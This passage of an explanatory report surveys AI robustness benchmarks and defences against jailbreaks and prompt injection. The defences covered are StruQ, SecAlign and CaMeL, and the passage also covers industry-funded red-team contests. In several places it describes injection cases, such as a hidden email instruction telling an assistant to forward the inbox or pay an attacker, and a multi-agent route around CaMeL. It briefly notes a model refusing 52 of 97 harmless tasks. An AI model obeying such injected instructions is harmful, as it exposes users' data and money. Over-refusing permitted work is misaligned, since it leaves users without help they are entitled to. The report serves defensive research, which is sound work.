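A single average can also hide differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that networks trained with L∞ attacks were much less robust on pictures of deer than on most other classes.

The ranking also ignores how much accuracy a defence loses in ordinary use, although the list shows each model's accuracy without an attack. Bunzel, a researcher at Fraunhofer SIT and the Technical University of Darmstadt, compared the models with undefended ones. The robust models on the main list had an average ordinary accuracy of 87.49%, 12 points below the best undefended model, at 99.50%. When he compared networks of the same design, the average gap was 7.6 points, but this figure is approximate because he had to use a similar design for about half the models.

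A defence's effect on ordinary accuracy can look small or large, depending on the comparison. Livermore's model misclassifies 6.3% of pictures when nobody is attacking it. That is only slightly worse than the 5.2% for the ordinary network that RobustBench includes for reference, but more than twelve times the 0.5% for the best undefended model. A firm that already uses the best model would have to accept the extra errors every day in exchange for protection against an attack that might never come.

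Another problem with the budget is that a change within 8/255 can alter what a picture shows, yet benchmarks still treat the original label as correct. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would score only about 90% on AutoAttack's pictures, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its label. One picture of a horse, for example, stopped looking like a horse. They also calculated that the accuracy of larger networks would level off near 90%. A perfect score would require agreeing with labels that people reject, so the leader's 73.71% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

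### Does the benchmark measure the wrong attack?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and three colleagues, argues that few real attackers would work within such a budget. On this view, researchers have spent years making models resistant to an attack that hardly anyone carries out. For example, someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose another picture, instead of making invisible changes to a particular one. The attackers who got past the commercial phishing detector described earlier did much the same.

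Croce and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They call resistance to small changes "necessary but not sufficient", and warn that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee that a model is safe to use. They add that the work has benefits outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret or better at adapting to new tasks.

Resistance to small changes in an image may be necessary only when an attacker can edit the digital picture. An attacker who can only put stickers on a road sign cannot adjust every pixel that a car's camera records, so a defence that stops stickers could be useful even if it scored zero on RobustBench.

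A better argument for the benchmark is that a narrow test can prove a claim false. In late 2020, RobustBench listed four defences with a robust accuracy below 2%, including one from ICLR and one from ICCV, a major computer vision conference. Reviewers had accepted both papers, yet the networks got fewer than three in a thousand attacked pictures right. If the inventors had claimed only that their networks resisted "realistic" attackers, nobody could have settled the matter so quickly, because people would have disagreed about which attackers were realistic. When the limit on alterations is fixed at 8/255, one altered picture within that limit is enough to show that the model fails on that picture.

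Both sides can be right, because they mean different uses of the score. RobustBench has been good at identifying defences that do not work and at showing which training methods improve on others. It is much less useful to a buyer choosing a model. The risk for research is that people come to respect the ranking because it is good for testing and comparing defences, and then treat a one-point rise as progress in security.

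### Benchmarks for language models

Text has no natural perturbation budget, so a benchmark for language models must define failure in some other way. Three benchmarks published in 2024 each define it differently.

HarmBench came from researchers at the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit in San Francisco), Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft. It contains a list of harmful requests, such as instructions for making a weapon, and a collection of attacks designed to get a model to comply. A separate language model classifies each reply by whether it complies with the request. The main score is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack worked. Researchers can use it to compare different attacks on one model or different models under the same attack.

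JailbreakBench has authors from the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and other institutions. Five of them had worked on RobustBench, and the new benchmark keeps several of its features, including a public ranking and clear threat models. It also stores successful jailbreak prompts so that others can repeat the attacks. The benchmark has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. The harmless requests make it possible to detect a model that stays safe by refusing almost everything. Such a model is like a robust classifier that has lost much of its ordinary accuracy.

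AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich and the start-up Invariant Labs, tests agents against prompt injection. The agents use simulated tools such as email and a bank account. A user might ask an agent to pay a bill, while a message in the account tells it to send money to the attacker. A program then checks the simulated account for both payments. This is more reliable than asking a language model to judge the agent's reply, because the account shows whether each payment was made. The method works only for attacks whose effects a program can check.

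The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used the AgentDojo benchmark in January 2025 and found that attacks written for the agent under test succeeded far more often than the benchmark's own. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities examined published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, even though many had very low reported attack success rates.

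Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues found the same pattern with images, but it may be harder to correct with jailbreaks. AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, but it calculates new changes for each network and so adapts to the model to some extent, whereas a stored list of jailbreak prompts stays the same. Once the prompts are public, a developer can train a model to refuse them, perhaps unintentionally if they end up in the training data. The model's score then improves even if a reworded prompt would still succeed. There is also no obvious equivalent of RobustBench's three exclusions to keep out defences that a standard test can't judge.

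A low attack success rate can also mislead when attackers can retry. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are much harder than others and attackers learn from each failure. Even so, a benchmark that allows one attempt per request will usually understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

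Organisers can keep the requests and the definition of failure fixed, so that results remain comparable, while paying people to write new attacks for each defence. A good score would then be more convincing, but each new entry would require skilled labour, an expense that automatic benchmarks were meant to avoid.

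## What have joint teams built to protect language models and agents?

University and company researchers have jointly built two main kinds of defence against prompt injection. A team from the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta trained language models to ignore instructions hidden in the material they read. A team from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a system that restricts the software around the model without changing the model itself. The trained models remain useful, but adaptive attacks got past the early ones most of the time. CaMeL stopped most attacks in published tests, but agents complete fewer tasks when they use it.

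### Why a hidden instruction works

In the earlier example, an email assistant is summarising the day's messages when one of them tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant's software joins the user's request and the messages into one string of text and passes it to the language model. Developers trained the model to follow instructions, and only the wording of the string shows which ones came from the user, so the model may forward the inbox.

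*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection with older security flaws. Early payphones sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, and a tone of 2,600 hertz signalled that the caller had hung up. Callers could make free calls with a toy whistle from a cereal box that happened to produce that tone. Telephone companies eventually solved the problem by giving control signals their own channel. Databases had a similar flaw, which programmers now avoid by sending the command and the data separately.

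### StruQ: separate channels for instructions and data

Four Berkeley researchers developed StruQ, which applies the same idea to language models. A program called the front end puts the user's request in an instruction section and the email in a data section, with reserved markers between them. It also deletes those markers from incoming messages, so an attacker can't type one to end the data section early.

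The researchers then trained a model to use this format. Some training examples had an extra instruction in the data section, which the model had to ignore to answer correctly. In the email example, the model should treat the instruction to forward the inbox as more text to summarise.

This separation is weaker than the one in a database. A properly written database query can't run data as a command, but a language model still reads both sections as one sequence and has only learned to treat them differently. In the researchers' tests, every attack written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. Attacks that a second language model wrote and refined succeeded 9% of the time against a Llama model, down from 97%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of characters, still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

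Some months later, OpenAI researchers introduced a related scheme with more than two levels of authority. It ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini.

### SecAlign: preferring the safe answer

Meta joined the work for the next version. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, identified a gap in StruQ's training, which raised the probability of the right reply but did not directly lower the probability of the wrong one. A language model can write so many possible replies that the right one can become more likely while the reply that obeys the attacker stays almost as likely as before. In an image classifier with only ten classes, by contrast, raising the probability of the right class must lower the others.

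SecAlign therefore trains on sets of three texts: an input with an injected instruction, a good reply that answers the user, and a bad reply that answers the injection. The researchers produced these automatically by pasting the instruction from one task in a public dataset into the data of another. Nobody had to write attacks or judge replies. The training then minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β · (G − B))

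G is how much the logarithm of the good reply's probability has changed since training began, and B is the corresponding change for the bad reply. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how close the model must stay to its starting point.

G and B both start at 0, and the loss starts at 0.69. If the good reply stays equally likely and the bad one becomes about 485 million times less likely, B falls to −20 and the loss falls to 0.13. Such large changes are realistic because the probability of any exact reply is tiny to begin with.

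The table shows how often the strongest attacks succeeded against two models:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign did not worsen either model's answers to ordinary requests, but the security test was narrow. The researchers inserted one command, to print a particular word, into 208 tasks and counted an attack as successful only if the reply began with that word.

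### What Meta and Berkeley released

SecAlign made larger models worse at working as agents. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in *Meta-SecAlign* and tested the model on the AgentDojo benchmark. Without any attack, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

One cause was that the training examples put nearly all the injected instructions at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. In AgentDojo, that instruction is often the user's request. Such an assistant might return nothing when a user asks it to summarise the day's email.

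The team moved about half of the injected instructions to the beginning of the data. They also used example replies written by the model itself, so that it would not have to imitate an older model's style. With these two changes the 70-billion-parameter model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

The defended model beat the original partly because the original often failed to issue a usable command or kept repeating itself. The researchers could not fully explain why their training fixed this. On a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, the defence slightly reduced the share of completed tasks, from 89.7% to 87.6%. This result is probably a better guide to how the defence affects task completion.

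The team released the code and two Meta-SecAlign models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models' licences allow commercial use. Sizhe Chen, who worked at both Berkeley and Meta, and Chuan Guo of Meta contributed equally to the technical work. Meta-BAIR Commons, a programme that links Meta with Berkeley's AI laboratory, funded the work from 2024 to 2026. IBM and Nvidia were among Berkeley's other supporters.

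### Later attacks and the Berkeley group's response

The team had already found that GCG succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter model 47.1% of the time, and later attacks succeeded more often. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model to attack each defended model and gave it ten attempts per task. The attacker model succeeded on 94.0% of tasks against a version of Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign's training, and on 97.9% against the undefended version. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded against the same defended model only 28.9% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* had reported a similar gap for most of the defences it covered.

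Berkeley researchers have since proposed two improvements. The first changes the behaviour that SecAlign uses as a reference. SecAlign keeps the new model close to the undefended one, which often obeys orders hidden in an email, so some of the weakness remains. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the new model's behaviour on an attacked email with the original model's behaviour on the same email without the hidden order. With no hidden order to obey, the original model can summarise the inbox well, so this standard is both safe and useful.

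SecPO also uses adversarial training. An attacking model makes up to 240 attempts to improve each injected instruction, and the defended model learns from the best one. On AgentDojo, attackers who could make 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the SecPO model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The SecPO model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of usefulness.

SecOPD, the second improvement, scores each token (a word or part of a word) in a reply. If an assistant writes a good summary of an email and then forwards the inbox, a single score for the whole reply doesn't show which part was wrong. Peng and colleagues instead use the original model, given the clean email, to calculate how likely each successive token is, which gives the summary high scores and the forwarding command low ones. The trained attacker's success rate fell from 94.0% to 9.0%, and the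 model's usefulness stayed within a few percentage points of the original's.

These are large improvements, but the group that designed the defences also ran the tests, and an attack aimed specifically at SecPO could succeed more often. The main SecPO tests also exclude attackers who can read the model's parameters, even though the researchers have published those parameters. They argue that attacks calculated from the parameters produce garbled text that a simple filter can catch, and they also report better resistance to GCG.

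### CaMeL: limiting what an email can cause

CaMeL is designed to limit the harm when a hidden instruction fools the model that reads it. It builds on an idea from the software developer Simon Willison, who proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) that an assistant's work be split between two language models, so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text.

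The 2025 paper that introduced CaMeL, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, came from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Its ten authors include Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr of ETH, who also worked on AgentDojo. In the email example, CaMeL works like this:

1. A trusted model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the email. It writes a short program that fetches today's messages, has them summarised and shows the summary to the user.
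2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. An isolated model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary. The interpreter stores the result without showing it to the trusted model.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the rules allow that use.

The hidden instruction reaches only the isolated model, which can't forward anything. The program has no forwarding step, and nothing in the email can add one. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, for instance by making the isolated model leave out a message or report a false deadline.

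The fourth step matters when the task involves sending something. Suppose the user wants the summary sent to Bob, whose address is in one of the messages. The isolated model has to find the address, and a malicious message could cause it to return the attacker's address instead. Willison's original design would then have sent the summary to the attacker.

CaMeL's interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and these labels carry over to anything derived from it. An address taken from an email therefore counts as untrusted. If a rule allows sending only to known contacts, the program stops or asks the user to approve the new address.

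Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, praised CaMeL for relying on established security engineering instead of more AI. He argued that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate because attackers will look for the other 1%. He was less comfortable with CaMeL's rules, because somebody has to write and maintain them, and users who see too many requests for approval may start to agree to everything. CaMeL's designers acknowledge both problems and say that they have not fully solved prompt injection.

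### What CaMeL costs, and where it fails

In CaMeL, the trusted model has to write the whole program before any of the data is read. If an email says that the important details are in a shared document, an ordinary assistant can open the document, but an assistant using CaMeL can do so only if the program already allows for it. The trusted model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance.

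In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the CaMeL defence with five language models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent assigns work to four others. Protecting every agent with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The loss may shrink as models get better at planning, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

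They also found a way past CaMeL when several agents work together. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent fetched the data, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. The coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent therefore trusted an order hidden in the applicants' data and emailed the data to an outside address.

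Like StruQ, the remedy separates instructions from data. One agent must send them to another separately, and CaMeL's interpreter enforces this. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the remedy. On the maintenance tasks, the remedy reduced the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the original CaMeL paper, worked on this too.

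Those attacks came from AgentDojo's fixed collection, and none of them succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that confidence in defences that restrict the software around a model is premature, because their developers usually report results against attacks that are older than the defence.

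CaMeL also depends on its interpreter being correct. Suppose a program starts by recording that no email is urgent, and changes that record only if it finds an urgent one. If it finds none, the interpreter may still label the record as trusted, even though its value depended on the emails' contents. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order, so that developers can check a plan before it runs. It is unclear whether any company uses CaMeL in a product.

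### Six designs for safer agents

Debenedetti, Tramèr and Google's Daniel Fabian, who co-wrote the CaMeL paper, also contributed to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). This guide for developers describes six ways to build an agent for a limited job. The paper's authors included two IBM researchers, one of them Beat Buesser, who led the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Others came from ETH Zurich, EPFL, Google, the telecoms company Swisscom and the start-up Invariant Labs, and Willison's 2025 post about the paper also lists Microsoft. Authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did most of the work.

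All six designs limit what untrusted text can do once it has entered the system:

| Design | How an email assistant could use it | What the assistant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a ready-made command, such as "show unread mail", and never sees the result | Summarising, and any request the developer did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads any email | Changing the steps because of something in an email |
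| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice | Free-form summaries, and tasks that require comparing messages |
| Dual model | One model plans, and another without tools reads the email and returns results that the first can use but not see | Letting the planning model decide what to do from the content |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Any action the program does not include |
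| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that take account of the exact wording of the request |

The action selector gives the strongest protection but is the least useful for handling email, because a model that never reads email can't summarise it. Map-reduce is a good compromise for sorting. If a separate model reads each message and can answer only "yes" or "no", the worst result of a malicious message is that it is misfiled.

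Context minimisation protects against malicious instructions in the user's own prompt, which the user may have pasted from a website without noticing or written as an attack. The paper's example is a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's words and then writes the reply from the search results.

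A fixed plan can still be dangerous if its steps are too general. Suppose a file-organising assistant has committed to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. A hidden instruction could direct it to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the designs to ten imaginary products, including an email and calendar assistant. They expect a fixed plan or a dual model to reduce that assistant's usefulness only slightly, because it should rarely need the content of an email to choose its actions. Both designs leave the content of outgoing mail open to manipulation. If the user replies to an attacker's message, hidden text in that message could make the assistant encode confidential information in the reply as invisible characters. Asking the user to approve each email would stop many attacks, but even a careful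 user would miss invisible characters, and checking a long email by voice is difficult.

The ten cases are arguments about how each design should behave, not measurements of products in use. The prediction that an email assistant would lose little is plausible for simple requests like a summary, but less convincing for a request to deal with whatever has come in that day, because the assistant can't know what to do until it has read the messages.

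### How much usefulness does protection cost?

Later research supports the concern about open-ended requests. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most could not handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. It also found that 33 needed extra computing and 18 relied heavily on a second language model. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much slower than simpler defences that filter the input or add warnings to the prompt.

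*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on newly written attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which inspects untrusted text before the agent reads it, allowed 7.5% of attacks to succeed and completed 90% of tasks. The 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model had the same attack success rate as the undefended agent.

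These figures probably overstate PromptArmor's advantage, though they make it look like the better choice for most users. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so the difference between CaMeL and PromptArmor could be as few as two successful attacks. PromptArmor also relies on recognising malicious text, so an attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through, whereas rewording won't add a forwarding step to CaMeL's program.

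How much protection an agent needs depends on its job. An assistant that only shows its owner a summary does limited damage when it fails, so training the model or adding a filter may be enough. An assistant that can send money or confidential files needs firm limits on its actions, even if those limits make it refuse some useful requests.

Researchers still have trouble measuring the trade-off between security and usefulness in a single test. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced more open-ended tasks to test whether defended agents remain practical. Its designers concede that their attacks are fairly weak against the latest models, so it mainly measures usefulness.

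### Who can build these defences?

Training a model to resist prompt injection requires access to its weights, the internal parameters that training adjusts. A university can supply the computing needed for small models. The SecAlign team used four Nvidia A100 processors to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They could do this because Meta and Mistral had published the models. Only the developer can apply this kind of training to a closed model such as GPT-5.5.

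Outsiders can also test a closed model only with black-box attacks. The SecAlign team could try handwritten attacks on GPT-4o mini, but not GCG. One simple attack succeeded 1% of the time, but that is weak evidence of how the model would do against the attacks that had broken StruQ.

Outsiders can build the other kind of defence around a model they only rent. James Peters-Gill, who had no institutional affiliation, and his colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere ran CaMeL with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 through a commercial service. They had to cope with the models' existing safety training, which led Fable 5 to refuse 52 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks. Outsiders can build most published defences in the same way. The survey found that only four of the 41 defences it covered required developers to replace the agent's language model.

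Developers can also combine the two approaches, which the Meta-SecAlign team regards as complementary. CaMeL's isolated model does simpler work than the trusted one, so it can be smaller and run on the user's computer. An outside developer could use a closed model to write the program and an open one, trained with SecPO, to read the email on the user's computer. The closed model's provider would then never see the messages. The SecPO training would also make a hidden instruction less likely to corrupt the summary, which CaMeL's rules can't prevent it from doing.

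## What else do firms give university researchers, and on what conditions?

Besides running joint laboratories, firms give university researchers money, computing credits, prizes and access to models. Conditions range from almost none for gifts to close control in some contests. Students in Amazon's 2026 university contest, for example, had to write one technical article and needed the company's written approval before submitting any other paper about their work. Firms have the most power over research on closed models, because they decide who may use the models and can suspend a researcher's account.

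### Gifts, fellowships and sponsored projects

A gift usually has the fewest conditions. The firm pays a university to support a professor's research, the professor decides what to study and publish, and the university's ordinary rules determine who owns any invention. The firm can still influence the subject if it invites proposals and chooses which to fund. Amazon, for example, is accepting proposals for its research awards from 1 October to 11 November 2026, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Research Awards opens Fall 2026 call for proposals* (2026). These awards have generally combined unrestricted money with credits for Amazon's cloud services. Gifts often cover only about a year, so a professor who hopes for another has a reason to choose a subject the firm will like.

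A fellowship supports a particular student, often for more than one year. In return, the firm gets to know people it may want to hire. The student and supervisor normally choose the topic and publish as they wish. Google's fellowship for Nicolas Papernot, for instance, did not stop him from developing CleverHans with researchers at OpenAI, a Google competitor.

In a sponsored project, the firm pays for work with a set plan, budget and end date. The contract settles who owns the results. It usually gives the firm a few weeks to read a paper before the researchers submit it, so the firm can remove confidential information or apply for a patent. Meta's programme with Berkeley, which funded the SecAlign work from 2024 to 2026, led to fairly open research. The Berkeley researchers had chosen the problem before Meta joined, and the joint team published its results.

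### Buying a vote in a consortium

In a consortium, several organisations pay a yearly fee towards a shared research programme. ISEAI's *Membership Information* sets out typical terms. ISEAI, the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, follows a model that the US National Science Foundation uses for research centres shared by universities and industry, although the foundation has not yet formally recognised it. Each member has a representative on a board that advises on which research to support:

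| Membership | Yearly fee | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Associate | $25,000 | ½ |
| Full | $50,000 | 1 |
| Platinum | $100,000 | 2 |

A vote costs $50,000 a year at every membership level. If one platinum, two full and four associate members joined, the centre would collect $300,000 a year and spend $270,000 of it directly on research. The platinum member would pay $100,000 for two of the six votes on a $300,000 programme, which is a good bargain if the other members want similar research.

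Members may read proposed publications before the public does and use the centre's inventions and software without paying royalties. All members have these rights, so no firm can keep a result to itself. This arrangement works better for tools that every company needs, such as a way to test a power station's control software, than for an invention that one firm hopes to sell.

On 15 September 2026 Amazon became a founding sponsor of the Cyber Autonomy Initiative at CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security and privacy institute. According to CyLab (2026), Amazon can work directly with the initiative's researchers, contribute to its research direction and take part in its technical advisory activities. CyLab expects to release the resulting technology as open source, which would let Amazon's competitors use it too. Any organisation could also adapt parts of it privately for its own systems.

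The initiative mainly studies the use of AI to attack and defend ordinary computer systems, so most of its work falls outside AI security. Its central project, the Cyber Autonomy Arena, will let researchers test complete attack and defence systems against one another. CyLab wants the arena to favour no vendor. Eli Fisher, a product strategist at Amazon's cloud business, which sells security products, said common benchmarks would help the field. He is probably right, but a sponsor that advises on a benchmark can suggest tasks at which its own products do well. Open code should make such bias easier for outsiders to detect.

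Amazon was also a founding sponsor of two earlier CyLab programmes, on connected devices and on security for large organisations. In October 2025 it set up a separate hub with Carnegie Mellon that pays for joint research, doctoral fellowships and workshops on AI. A university may hesitate to offend a sponsor that supports several of its programmes, even if each contract leaves researchers free to publish.

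### Computing credits

Credits let researchers use a firm's models or computers without paying. In March 2025 OpenAI formed NextGenAI, a consortium of 15 institutions including MIT, Harvard, Oxford and the Boston Public Library. OpenAI promised them $50 million in research grants, money for computing and access to its models (*Introducing NextGenAI*, 2025). Divided equally, that would be about $3.3 million each, but OpenAI did not publish each institution's share or the split between cash and credits.

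The institutions appear to have chosen their own projects. Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital wanted to diagnose rare diseases sooner, Ohio State listed medicine, manufacturing and farming among its subjects, and Oxford's Bodleian Library planned to transcribe rare texts. None of OpenAI's examples concerned attacks on AI. MIT's students and staff could use the support to train and adapt their own models, which might include security work. OpenAI's announcement contains no terms on publication or ownership, and no end date.

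Credits cost a firm less than their face value because the firm pays only to run its own machines. Credits also make researchers more likely to use that firm's products. A student with free access to an OpenAI model has a good reason to test a defence on it instead of paying to use a competitor's. That choice can determine which company's weaknesses the student finds, even if it doesn't distort the result.

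### Amazon's contest for universities

A contest gives a firm more control over the problem, because the firm writes the rules, supplies the systems and decides what counts as success. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Amazon ran for ten university teams from November 2024 to July 2025. Five teams built programs that tried to get harmful help from AI coding assistants, and the other five built assistants meant to resist these attempts. Each tournament had 5,000 conversations, 200 between each attacker and each defender.

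An attacker won a conversation if the assistant wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. Amazon's software looked for the flaws, and three security experts decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with an attack. Working out what every piece of code did would have taken the experts too long, so they looked at what the attacker had asked for. If the request was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, even harmless code, the attacker won.

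Because this rule rewards an assistant for refusing, Amazon tested the assistants on ordinary tasks as well, and sharply reduced a team's score if its assistant had become less useful. It also reduced an attacker's score for repeating similar attacks.

Amazon built a new model with 8 billion parameters for the defending teams, because attackers would soon have recognised a public model and could have studied its parameters. The contest therefore covered only black-box attacks. Attackers also had to write in English or readable code, use no more than five prompts per conversation and send each within 45 seconds. These limits made it practical to judge thousands of conversations, but they gave the teams no reason to study slower attacks or attacks in other languages.

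The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won the defenders' prize and Purdue University the attackers', according to CIIRC, an institute at the Czech Technical University, whose team came second among the defenders. Each university received $250,000 for taking part. The two winning teams each received another $250,000, and each runner-up received $100,000. The grants and prizes add up to $3.2 million, but CMU Portugal, a partnership that supported one of the teams, puts Amazon's total investment in the teams at more than $5 million. The rest was probably cloud computing and other help.

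Amazon ran a second contest from February to September 2026, with the winners due in October. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists eight American and two European universities. This time the assistants had to build and modify web applications, and the attacking programs looked for flaws in the finished applications. Teams also received access to Nova Forge, Amazon's service for building customised models, according to the title of the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*.

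The rules for 2026, in Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, contain unusually detailed terms:

- **Money:** the $250,000 goes to the university and should pay for two full-time students and one month of a professor's salary. The university may spend no more than 35% on administration.
- **Required publication:** each team must write an article detailed enough for others to repeat the work, and Amazon publishes it.
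- **Other papers:** the team must send these to Amazon at least two weeks before the submission deadline. It needs written approval and must make any changes Amazon requests to protect confidential or "other sensitive information".
- **Ownership:** the team or its university owns the system it builds, apart from Amazon's materials. Amazon receives a permanent, royalty-free licence to use and sell the team's work, and can demand the source code and data.
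- **Output:** Amazon owns everything the systems generate during the contest. Teams may not publish any of it without permission.

The last condition matters most to an attacking team, because its best evidence is a conversation in which an assistant gave harmful help. The team can describe its method but needs Amazon's permission to publish the conversation. Amazon Science's rules for the first contest, also titled *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, set the same grant and similarly limit publication.

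Amazon has good reason for these limits, since the conversations may contain working malicious code. But "other sensitive information" is broad enough to include a finding that embarrasses the company. The requirement that every team publish an article on its methods and results is a partial safeguard, but anyone who wants to check those results against the original conversations still depends on Amazon.

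### Public contests and who gets the data

Other contests let almost anyone attack a system and pay for successful attacks. In Microsoft's contest, *LLMail-Inject*, 839 entrants wrote emails to try to make an email assistant send a message to an outside address (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). To succeed, an email had to reach the language model, get past the defences and make the model use its email tool correctly. Entrants learned which objectives an email had met, but could not see what the model wrote.

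Microsoft told entrants how the defences worked, so they could design adaptive attacks. It then strengthened the defences for a second phase, in which it blocked emails that closely resembled attacks from the first. The organisers came from Microsoft and European research institutes, and entrants who had submitted prize-winning attacks became co-authors of the paper. They released the contest software and all the data, including 208,095 different prompts.

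Anyone, including an independent university group, can now repeat these attacks on a newer model without asking Microsoft. When the researchers did so, the attacks succeeded 32% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, compared with less than 5% for attacks in older benchmarks. But like JailbreakBench's public prompts, the attacks will become less informative as developers train on them.

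Gray Swan, a security start-up with links to Carnegie Mellon, has released less from its contests. In March and April 2025 it ran the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and firms including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Across 44 situations, entrants tried to make 22 models break rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), they succeeded against every model, more than 62,000 times in total. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

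Gray Swan's next contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, focused on hidden instructions. In most of the 41 situations, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary for the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

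| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Prizes | Attacks released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, December 2024 to April 2025 | 839 | 461,640 | Cash, by order and difficulty | All |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | $171,800 | Kept for a private leaderboard |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | 464 | About 272,000 | $40,000 | 95 |

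The 95 public attacks from the arena are about 1% of the 8,648 that succeeded. They are among the least useful for studying leading commercial models, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on an open model, Qwen, but failed against every closed one. Each participating firm received the attacks on its own models and on open models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received everything. University researchers can download the test software and ask Gray Swan to evaluate a model on a larger collection of 2,679 attacks, but they can't study that collection themselves.

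Gray Swan kept the earlier contest's leaderboard private "to prevent overfitting to known attacks and active misuse". A private collection of attacks remains a fair test for longer, and criminals could try published attacks on products in use. But Abdelnabi and colleagues list the unreleased data as a shortcoming of the earlier contest. Without the data, other researchers can't check whether the judges marked attacks correctly or work out why a defence failed.

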